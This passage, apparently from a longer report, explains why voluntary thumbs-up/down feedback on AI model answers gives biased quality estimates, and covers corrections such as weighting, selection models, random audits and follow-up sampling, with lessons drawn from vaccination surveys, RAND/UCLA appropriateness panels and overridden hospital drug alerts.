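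Both large surveys gave more weight to underrepresented groups to try to correct for an unrepresentative mix of respondents. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey weighted by both, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and rural residence also contributed to the errors, since neither large survey adjusted for them.

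The official figures could also be wrong, because states reported some vaccinations late. However, a 5% error in the CDC's count could explain at most 5 of the 17 points, and a 10% error at most 10. Some of the gap might also come from people misreporting their own vaccination, the equivalent of label error. Comparing a survey with an official count can't separate this from self-selection. Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently from the other two surveys, so recruitment may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

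Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They belong to the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, after which the survey is named. They argued that the survey performed well for its intended goals, and that the measure Bradley and colleagues used applies only to estimates of a level, such as the share of adults vaccinated. The survey's stated purpose was to compare places, periods and groups, and a constant error would cancel out of such comparisons.

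The error grew, though, from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states was poor in March (a rank correlation of 0.31 with the official ranking) but much better in May (0.78). Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) give the defence some support in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. Using survey data from India and the United States, they found that the bias affected estimates of change over time less than estimates of levels. The same was true of estimates of differences between men and women in the US data.

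Yang and colleagues' results from India also show that a careful design doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 responses a week, and its estimates were too high by 37 points on average. A telephone survey designed to give everyone a chance of selection had about 2,700, and its estimates were still 14 points too high.

### Deriving the error of a voluntary sample

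The disputed measure comes from *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), which shows that the error of a sample average always equals the product of three terms. This makes it possible to work out how informative a voluntary sample is.

Suppose an assistant gives $N$ answers and users judge every one, even when they don't leave a label. Let $G = 1$ if the user judges the answer good and $G = 0$ if not. Let $R = 1$ if the user leaves a label and $R = 0$ if not. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over all $N$ answers. Then $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the true approval rate, and $f = \mathbb{E}[R]$ is the share of answers with a label.

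The product $RG$ is 1 only when a user both approves and responds. The positive share of the labels received is therefore $\mathbb{E}[RG]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, and its error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RG]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} - \mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[RG] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.$$

A covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ between two quantities times both of their standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

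$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G.$$

The first term, $\rho$, is the correlation between responding and the answer. It is negative if people who disapprove are more likely to respond, and in a random sample it is zero on average. The middle term depends on the share of answers without a label and falls to zero when everyone responds. The last term, $\sigma_G$, measures how much verdicts vary and is zero if all users agree. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the labels were collected, provided they record what people think.

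In the 10,000-answer example, users judge 88% of the answers good but leave only 88 favourable and 60 unfavourable labels. Here $f = 0.0148$ and $\sigma_G = \sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12} \approx 0.325$. The covariance is $0.0088 - 0.0148 \times 0.88 = -0.0042$, which makes the correlation about −0.11. The identity then gives

$$-0.1076 \times 8.159 \times 0.325 \approx -0.285,$$

which is the gap between the 59% that the operator sees and the true 88%.

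Meng then asks how large a random sample would have to be to do equally well. The verdicts of $m$ randomly chosen users have a mean squared error of about $\sigma_G^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the *effective sample size*:

$$m = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.0150}{0.0116} \approx 1.3.$$

The 148 volunteered labels therefore estimate the approval rate about as well as verdicts on 1.3 randomly chosen answers would, if the operator could get them. A single random verdict can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, so it would miss by 12 points most of the time and by 88 points the other 12% of the time. The 148 labels miss by about 28 points nearly every time, which is only slightly better in mean squared error.

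Real surveys can lose as much of their effective sample size. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey, which had 250,000 responses a week, had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. In India, Yang and colleagues found median effective sample sizes of 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey.

Even a tiny correlation between responding and holding a particular view matters when most people don't respond. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would measure his support only about as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

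### Why more volunteers do not help

Voluntary feedback usually covers a few per cent of answers, and getting more of it from the same kind of people may not help at all. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains why people expect enough data to solve the problem eventually. A sample of 99% of the population would be almost exactly right even if it were somewhat biased, so it seems that any move towards 99% should help.

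The table applies the identity to four cases. In each case, users judge 88% of the answers good. The last column allows for chance variation in who responds.

| | Labels received | Positive share | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (1% and 5% respond) | 148 | 59% | −0.11 | 1.3 |
| 100 times as many answers | 14,800 | 59% | −0.11 | 1.3 |
| Both response rates ten times higher | 1,480 | 59% | −0.37 | 1.3 |
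| Response rates of 1% and 2% | 112 | 79% | −0.03 | 10 |

With 100 times as many answers, nothing in the identity changes, but the wrong figure of 59% looks more precise. If we treat the labels as a random sample, it is about 11 standard errors from the truth in the starting case and about 108 with a million answers. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*, because a larger biased sample makes people more certain of a wrong figure.

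Raising both response rates tenfold increases the share of answers with a label, but it also strengthens the correlation from −0.11 to −0.37, which exactly cancels the benefit. Even if every dissatisfied user and one in five satisfied users responded, the operator would have 2,960 labels and a positive share of 59%. A more visible feedback button could easily have this effect if it raised both groups' response rates by the same factor.

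Bringing the two response rates closer together helps. In the last row, fewer dissatisfied users respond than in the starting case. The operator has 36 fewer labels, but they are several times as informative. A hundred verdicts from randomly chosen users would give a far better estimate than any of these cases, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

An operator can't calculate the correlation from the labels alone, because everyone who left a label has $R = 1$. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it from the error only because they had the official count.

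The identity also doesn't account for whether users are right. In this example, 80% of answers are correct. The positive share is off from that figure by about 20 points instead of 28, and the 148 labels are as informative as nearly four random answers checked by an expert who makes no mistakes. The labels look better by this standard only because label error and self-selection partly cancel here.

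### What an operator can borrow

An operator can adapt Yahoo's design by choosing past answers at random and asking the users who received them to rate them. It should ask people who have never left a rating, whom the Yahoo analysis missed, as well as those who often do. The users have to rate their own conversations, because outside annotators' scores matched users' ratings poorly for Amazon's task assistant.

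Airbnb's design works well for users who ignore such a request. The operator can offer a random half of them a reward and subtract one group's results from the other's, as in the coupon table. It could also offer rewards of several sizes. If the labels became steadily less favourable as more people responded, those who still didn't respond would probably be even less satisfied, although this would be a guess.

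There is no official count of satisfied chatbot users, but an operator may have a complete record of something related, such as whether the code an assistant wrote passed the user's tests. If the tests passed in 60% of all conversations but only 40% of rated ones, the rated conversations aren't typical. Matching rates would be less informative because, as Bradley and colleagues warn, a sample can look representative on one question and be biased on another.

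The size and direction of the gap in these studies don't carry over to ratings of AI outputs. Voluntary ratings were too favourable at Yahoo and Airbnb, but too unfavourable in the invented example. Airbnb guests and hosts review each other, and guests' reviews are public, so guests have reasons to be kind or say nothing. A person who gives a chatbot a thumbs-down doesn't risk offending a host. Listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast had steered their stations towards songs they liked.

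The direction of the error can change even for one question in one country. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, and found errors from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021, seven underestimated the vaccination rate. Most later surveys overestimated it, so a correction based on the early ones would have raised figures that were already too high.

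## Correcting voluntary feedback by statistical means

Any statistical correction for self-selection has to supply something that the volunteered labels lack. In the 10,000-answer example, 0.88% of the answers receive a favourable label and 0.60% an unfavourable one. If $J$ is the share of answers that users judge good, and $r_g$ and $r_b$ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, the labels give the operator two equations:

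$$J\,r_g = 0.0088, \qquad (1-J)\,r_b = 0.0060.$$

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. The table gives three of the many solutions, all of which produce the same labels.

| Users who judge the answer good | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.76% | 1.2% |
| 88% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.93% | 12% |

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, and more labels of the same kind don't solve it. The operator can conclude only that the satisfaction rate lies between 0.88% (if every silent user was dissatisfied) and 99.4% (if every silent user was satisfied). To narrow that range, the operator needs either an assumption about the silent users or new data from them.

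### Weighting the labels by topic

*Post-stratification* sorts all the answers into groups, finds the fraction of each group's labels that are positive, and averages these fractions, weighting each group by its number of answers instead of its number of labels. It gives the right result if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to leave a label.

Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are about cooking and half about tax. Users judge 95% of the cooking answers and 81% of the tax answers good, and for both topics 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users respond. On average, the operator receives 47.5 favourable and 12.5 unfavourable labels about cooking, and 40.5 and 47.5 about tax. The positive shares are 79% and 46%. Because the topics have equally many answers, the corrected figure is the average of the two shares, 63%. This is slightly closer to the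 true 88% than the raw 59% is, but still 25 points too low. The method corrects for the larger number of labels about tax, but not for the higher response rate of dissatisfied users within each topic.

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each label as if it stood for many answers. If 1.2% of cooking answers get a label, each of those labels counts for about 83 answers. For tax, where the rate is 1.76%, each label counts for about 57. The result is again 63%, because the weights contain the same information about topics. The operator can't learn from the labels what share of satisfied users respond. If it knew that the share was 1%, it could count each of the 88 favourable labels 100 times and get 8,800, the correct number.

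Analysts usually estimate response rates from data they have on all users, such as topic, country or type of account. They then have to assume that, among users who are alike in these respects, whether someone responds is unrelated to their opinion. *Survey Estimation Under Informative Nonresponse with Follow-up* points out that nobody can test this assumption with the respondents' data alone.

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) shows how much error can remain after adjustment. The centre applied various elaborate adjustments to online surveys of volunteers, with samples of up to 8,000 interviews, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks. Before adjustment, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and no adjustment brought that average below 6.

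### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that allows response to depend on opinion. Imagine lining up all users by how willing they are to respond, from $u = 0$ for the most willing to $u = 1$ for the least, and let $m(u)$ be the average opinion at each point. The average opinion of all users is then

$$\int_0^1 m(u)\,du.$$

Volunteers reveal $m(u)$ only near the start of the line. A reward offered to a random half of users, like Airbnb's coupon, shows what people slightly further along the line think. To get from there to the end of the line, Heckman's model assumes a particular curve. For a numerical rating it is

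$$m(u) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(u),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a position in the line into standard deviations on a bell curve. A related formula for yes-or-no answers keeps the result between 0 and 1. The method therefore needs something that changes who responds without changing what they think, and it needs the assumed curve to hold for people whom nobody has heard from. In the 10,000-answer example, those people make up 98.5% of the line.

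Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tested such methods where they knew the truth. In spring 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown and randomly assigned them different chances of winning a prepaid card. About 47% took part. The researchers could use official registers to look up the employment of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond. Misreporting was rare, with 98% of the answers to a question about applying for unemployment benefits matching the records.

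The registers showed that 57% of the population had a job before the lockdown. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the survey responses were consistent with any figure between 30% and 83%. Heckman's model gave an estimate of 83%, and a linear version gave 77%. Reweighting was more accurate than either model but left most of the bias. Adjusting for the respondents' municipalities hardly changed the results, and adjusting for age, sex, schooling and immigration status sometimes made them worse. Among people offered the best chances of a prize, adjusting for those four characteristics raised the error in the share who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

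Heckman's model failed because there were at least two kinds of nonrespondents. About 63% of people who responded without a reward had had a job, as had nearly all of those who responded only because of the reward. The model extended this trend to everyone else. But people who responded only after a reminder were less likely to have had a job, and many of those who never responded were probably more like them. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. A model that separated these two groups, using both the rewards and the reminders, gave a more accurate estimate.

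Chatbot users probably differ in a similar way, since some never notice the feedback button and others can't be bothered to use it. An operator might raise its rewards for feedback step by step and see satisfaction fall each time. If it assumed the fall would continue, it could be as wrong as the Norwegian models were.

### Cisco's model of chatbot feedback

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) propose a correction designed for chatbots. They describe it as a system of three agents, but the agents carry out the ordinary statistical steps of grouping, estimating and averaging.

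The system first converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers into topics. For each topic $c$, it counts the interactions $n_c$, the ratings $m_c$ and the favourable ratings $y_c$. A two-stage model then estimates the share of interactions that get a rating, $s_c$, and the share of ratings that are favourable, $q_c$:

$$m_c \sim \text{Binomial}(n_c, s_c), \qquad y_c \sim \text{Binomial}(m_c, q_c).$$

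The model is Bayesian, so it combines the counts with *priors*, which express what the analyst believes before seeing them. It also assumes that topics resemble one another to some degree, so it moves the estimate for a topic with few ratings towards the average. The system then averages the $q_c$, weighting each topic by its share of all interactions. This is post-stratification with steadier estimates for small topics. Like ordinary post-stratification, it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond.

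An extended version drops that assumption by giving each topic two response rates, $r_{g,c}$ for satisfied users and $r_{b,c}$ for dissatisfied ones. Each topic then has three unknowns but only two counts, so the identification problem returns. Morandi and Viswanathan overcome it with priors on the response rates. They centre the prior for $r_{g,c}$ on 7% and the prior for the ratio $r_{b,c}/r_{g,c}$ on 2.5, and let both vary. Their prior for the share of satisfied users is uninformative.

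Researchers tested the methods on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four model answers scored by GPT-4. They took 5,000 prompts with 20,000 answers and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true share of satisfactory answers 62.5%. They then hid these labels and simulated users. Satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

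| Method | Estimate of quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw positive share | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Two-stage model | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Two response rates, the same for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Two response rates per topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Two response rates per topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

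Only the interval from the informed model contained the true figure. The two-stage model was no more accurate than simple weighting, but an operator would have concluded from its narrow interval that quality was below 40%.

Testing a statistical model's predictions on data it hasn't seen, the usual check, wouldn't have revealed this. Morandi and Viswanathan measured how well several of the models predicted the feedback counts for a topic left out of the data. The two-stage model did nearly as well as the informed one, although its estimate of quality was 26 points too low. Both models can reproduce the counts, as can all three rows of the table for the 10,000-answer example.

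### How much the informed model knew in advance

The test favoured the informed model, because its prior for satisfied users' response rate was centred on 7%, the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range that the simulator used. The authors say they calibrated this figure to the simulator. They also repeated the simulation 50 times with newly drawn response rates, and the model's 95% interval contained the true value every time. But all 50 runs drew the rates from the same ranges, so they don't show what happens when the priors are wrong.

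The simulation covered increasingly strong bias by raising the maximum ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users' response rates. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio | Raw positive share | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
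| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the informed model performed worst of the three, because its prior was set for dissatisfied users to respond more often. An operator can't tell from the labels which case applies to its product.

Morandi and Viswanathan advise operators to set the centres of the priors from their own feedback counts. Satisfied users' response rate is set to twice the number of thumbs-ups per interaction, and the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' response rates is set to thumbs-downs divided by thumbs-ups. Both rules follow from assuming that half of the interactions are satisfactory. In the 10,000-answer example, they give 1.76% and 0.68, which imply 50% satisfaction, so the priors would pull the estimate towards 50% when the true figure is 88%.

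Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the assumption does little harm if true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But in their introduction they cite a real deployment in which the raw figure was 34% and the true quality 83%. If one ratio applied to all its users, dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Correcting with a ratio of 2.5 would have raised the 34% only to 56%.

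There is little evidence for that deployment. The figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), an earlier description of the method that shares an author with the 2026 paper. It is a defensive publication, made so that others can't patent the invention, and its abstract reports no data. Morandi and Viswanathan also call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it came from a correction rather than an independent check.

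The simulation was easier than real use in other ways. GPT-4 supplied the true labels, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for human judgement. Simulated users who responded always reported the true label. The researchers also dropped about half of the interactions because the clustering algorithm found no clear topic for them. An operator who did the same could estimate quality only for the answers that fit into topics, and would have to assume that it was similar for the rest.

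The paper's negative result is more secure than its positive one. Every Bayesian model without informed priors missed the true value by 22 to 33 points, as the two equations would lead one to expect. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the model against a small set of interactions whose quality is known, but an operator that has a randomly drawn set of this kind may not need the model.

### An audit of 400 answers

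An *audit sample* is a set of outputs that the operator draws at random and has labelled whether or not the users gave feedback. Since the draw doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, the share of correct answers in the sample differs from the true share only by chance. For a sample of $n$ answers with a share $p$ correct, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a sample of 400 answers, 80% of them correct, the margin of error is 3.9 points either way. This margin hardly depends on whether the product gave 10,000 answers or 10 million. Halving it would take four times as many labels. If two versions were compared using 400 answers each, the difference between them would have a margin of 5.5 points.

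The informed Cisco model had a margin of error of about 17 points with roughly 1,700 simulated ratings. About 30 randomly drawn answers with reliable labels would give about the same margin, without any assumption about who responds.

The labels have to be reliable, which usually requires expert reviewers who follow a written standard. Reviewers also have to label every answer in the random sample. If they skip the hard ones, the labeled answers are no longer a random sample, and the operator again has selection bias, this time from reviewers instead of users.

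To include every complaint in an audit, the operator could review all 60 answers with a thumbs-down and 340 drawn at random from the other 9,940, then count each of the 340 about 29 times. This is inverse-probability weighting, but the operator chose the probabilities and doesn't have to guess them. The margin of error for the overall share of correct answers would rise only to 4.2 points.

### Asking a random subset of silent users

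An operator that wants to know whether users are satisfied has to ask them, because experts can't tell it. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a random sample of the people who hadn't responded to a survey and trying much harder to reach them. Smith (2006) explains in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* that this lets a survey organisation concentrate its resources on fewer people. Statisticians still use the method. In *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) describe how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

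The two sets of answers combine as a weighted average. If $f$ is the share of answers with a volunteered label, $S$ the positive share of those labels and $S_0$ the positive share among the silent users who were followed up, then

$$\hat{J} = f\,S + (1-f)\,S_0.$$

In the 10,000-answer example, 88.4% of silent users are satisfied. If the operator asks 400 of them at random and all of them answer, the estimate is $0.0148 \times 0.59 + 0.9852 \times 0.884 \approx 0.88$, with a margin of about 3 points. Nearly all of the information comes from the follow-up, because volunteers are only 1.48% of users.

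The difficulty is getting people to answer. Suppose 90% of those asked reply, and 88.4% of the replies are favourable. Overall satisfaction is then between 80% (if everyone who didn't reply is dissatisfied) and 90% (if they are all satisfied), apart from sampling error. If only 30% reply, with the same share favourable, the range is 27% to 97%, and the operator knows little more than before asking.

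A follow-up can get answers from most people who didn't respond at first. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers followed up with 1,300 of the people who hadn't replied and got answers from more than 90% of them by offering money and, above all, a shorter questionnaire. A chatbot's operator could ask a single question about one answer, with the text of the conversation in view. It should vary how it asks, because a more visible request may reach people who never noticed the button, while a reward may persuade those who ignored it. If it wants to know whether the stated confidence seemed appropriate, it should ask before users learn how things turned out.

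### Calibrating a large set of labels with a small one

A follow-up can also show how to interpret the volunteered labels. If it finds that 88% of users are satisfied, the two equations at the start of this section give response rates of 1% and 5%, a ratio of 5. As long as the ratio stays the same, the operator can convert later positive shares with

$$J = \frac{k\,S}{k\,S + 1 - S},$$

where $k$ is the ratio. A positive share of 65% the next month would mean that about 90% of users were satisfied. The ratio is hard to measure precisely, though. A 3-point margin on the 88% leaves it anywhere between about 3.9 and 6.9. Since it can also change over time, the operator has to repeat the follow-up now and then.

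A more general method is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced. It combines a cheap label for every answer with a reliable label for a few. Volunteered ratings cover too few answers to serve as the cheap labels, but the operator can train a model on them to predict how users would rate any answer. If $\hat{Y}_i$ is the predicted label and $Y_i$ the reliable one, the estimate is

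$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\bigr).$$

The second term measures the predictions' average error and removes it. Suppose the predictions are favourable for 62% of all 10,000 answers. Among 400 audited answers, they are favourable for 60%, and reviewers find 78.5% correct. The estimate is $62 + (78.5 - 60) = 80.5\%$. This is higher than the reviewers' 78.5% because the audit happened to draw slightly too many answers of the kind that users dislike.

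The method depends on how the audited sample is chosen. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the method on housing data and found that all were biased when the reliable labels were missing not at random. Having experts check only the answers that users rated would therefore not be enough. The audited answers must also be kept out of the predictor's training data, because otherwise its errors look smaller than they are.

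An operator needs fewer reliable labels when the less reliable ones follow them closely. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the two. In the 10,000-answer example, users' verdicts have a correlation of about 0.43 with correctness, so even a verdict from every user would save only about 19% of the expert labels, or 75 out of 400. Predictions of those verdicts would probably save less.

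That saving requires a tuned version of the method, which gives poor predictions less weight. With the formula above, the saving would be only about 4%. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the tuned version can be worse than using the reliable labels alone if the correlation is too low for the sample size. An operator with a few dozen audited answers and a weak predictor may get a better estimate by ignoring the predictions.

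### Label error after the correction

With a perfect correction for self-selection, the operator would learn that 88% of users judge their answers good, although only 80% of the answers are correct. The Cisco paper aims to estimate the first figure, since it defines quality as whether a person would rate the interaction satisfactory. Surveys have the same problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites evidence of substantial measurement error in online surveys of volunteers, which still biases results after weighting.

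Correcting label error takes a separate step. If the operator knows the users' sensitivity $Se$ (the share of correct answers they approve) and specificity $Sp$ (the share of wrong answers they reject), it can use the Rogan-Gladen formula:

$$p = \frac{J + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same adjustment when a language model does the judging. With the example's values, the adjustment gives $(0.88 + 0.40 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 - 1) = 0.28/0.35 = 80\%$, which is correct. If the operator skips the correction for self-selection and uses the raw positive share of 59%, the result is −1.5%, which is impossible for a share.

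The formula also magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.35 turns a 3-point margin of error in satisfaction into one of nearly 9 points in correctness, even if the sensitivity and specificity are exact. To measure these, the operator needs reliable labels on answers that users have judged, and those judgments must not come only from users who chose to give them. An audit of 400 answers would include about 80 wrong ones, enough to measure the specificity to within 11 points. The same audit measures correctness directly to within 4 points, so the formula is useful mainly for applying an old audit to new feedback.

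That is risky if the model has changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that analysts who use language models as judges need to justify applying one set of error rates to several models. Suppose again that a new version's wrong answers are more convincing, so that satisfaction rises to 92% while accuracy stays at 80%. With the old specificity, the formula converts this to 91% correct, and the operator would report an 11-point improvement that didn't happen. An audit of 400 answers from the new version would usually give an accuracy estimate between 76% and 84%.

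## Expert review of appropriateness in hospitals, compliance and public offices

The reliability of an audit of 400 answers depends on the reviewers' labels. Medical experts have long produced such labels for decisions whose right answer isn't obvious. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate.

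### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Under this method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Panellists rate types of patient, using only what a doctor would know beforehand, so a bad outcome for one patient can't sway them. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) set out the steps in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*:

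1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of *indications*. Each describes a type of patient in enough detail that the same decision should suit everyone who fits the description. A list can run to hundreds of entries.
2. They recruit a panel, usually of nine experts from several specialties.
3. In the first round, panellists work alone and rate the procedure for each indication from 1 (the harms far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the harms).
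4. In the second round, the panellists meet. Each sees the spread of the group's ratings and his or her own, but not who gave the others. They discuss the indications on which they differ and rate the list again. The moderator doesn't press them to agree.
5. The researchers classify each indication by the median of the second ratings. A median of 7 to 9 means appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 1 to 3 inappropriate.

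The last step has an exception for disagreement. If at least three of the nine panellists give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give one from 7 to 9, the indication is labelled "uncertain" whatever the median. For example, ratings of 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, and a majority favours the procedure, but the label is "uncertain" because three panellists think it would do more harm than good.

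An AI operator could have a panel rate kinds of reply in the same way. Suppose a tenant asks whether she can sublet, and the assistant has only her lease. The panel would separately rate a flat "yes", a "yes" with a warning about later amendments, and a refusal to answer. If the panel had rated the "yes" with a warning 8 and the other two replies 2 before anyone complained, reviewers could use those ratings to label any flat "yes" in such cases too confident and any refusal too cautious.

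In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) gave the same indications to three separate panels to test whether they would reach the same verdicts. When judging whether a procedure was inappropriate, any two panels agreed on 94% to 96% of the indications for opening or bypassing blocked heart arteries, and on 70% to 88% of those for hysterectomy. Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only about 0.5 for both. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. An operator that finds 10% of its system's answers too confident might therefore have found 5% or 20% with other experts. It can still compare two versions of the system if it uses the same criteria for both.

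Evidence also suggests that the ratings predict what happens to patients. For *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures in Patients Considered Appropriate Candidates for Revascularization*, Hemingway, Crook and colleagues (2001) followed about 2,500 heart patients in London. Of the patients for whom bypass surgery was appropriate by a panel's ratings, 26% received only drugs. They died or had a heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had the operation. Doctors had chosen the treatments, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

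### What an overridden alert records

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may display an alert about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or too high a dose. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. An override looks like a "too cautious" label, and hospitals collect many of them. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts.

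Experts can check these labels against patients' records. The Becker's Hospital Review article *73 of medication related ehr alerts are overridden* describes a study by Karen Nanji and colleagues at a 793-bed hospital. Over three years, clinicians there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers considered about 60% of the overrides appropriate. A hospital that took every override as proof of a needless alert would therefore be wrong at least two times in five.

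The share of overrides that were appropriate varied greatly with the type of alert. When the system suggested a different drug because of a patient's poor kidney function, only 2.2% of the overrides were appropriate, compared with 26.4% when it did so because of the patient's age. HealthExec's *Study* reports on other research led by Nanji, in which clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts and about half of the overrides were appropriate. They overrode 78% of the recommendations about kidney function and 79% of those about age. The two studies covered different alerts, but together they suggest that a hospital that switched off its most overridden alerts could lose some of the most useful ones.

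*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode warnings about drug interactions most often. Reviewers judged eight randomly chosen overrides by each prescriber and found 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%). Many of the others put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage. The hospital could not have identified the appropriate overrides from the override rate alone.

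Clinicians who override an alert may not be judging it at all. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. For 650 of the overrides, they picked the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They may have meant this, or picked the nearest option to close the window. Either way, they rarely recorded that the advice was wrong.

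Acceptance can mislead too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians changed an order after an alert and then prescribed the original drug again. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours for the same patient. They also judged whether the alert suited the patient separately from how the physician responded. The distinction matters because a physician can be right to override a useful alert, for instance after weighing a real risk and deciding to accept it.

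### Finding faulty rules in angry comments

Some systems let clinicians type a reason for overriding an alert. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, used these notes to look for faulty alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Of the 282 rules that had triggered an alert in almost two years, 120 had drawn at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the first reviewer's conclusions. The reviewers found that 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were sound.

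The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking one. A clinician wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" about a patient who was already taking that beta blocker, which the system had filed under a different class. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

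Aaron and colleagues then tested whether a computer could put the 75 faulty rules at the top of a list. The AUC in the table is the probability that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one.

| Ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

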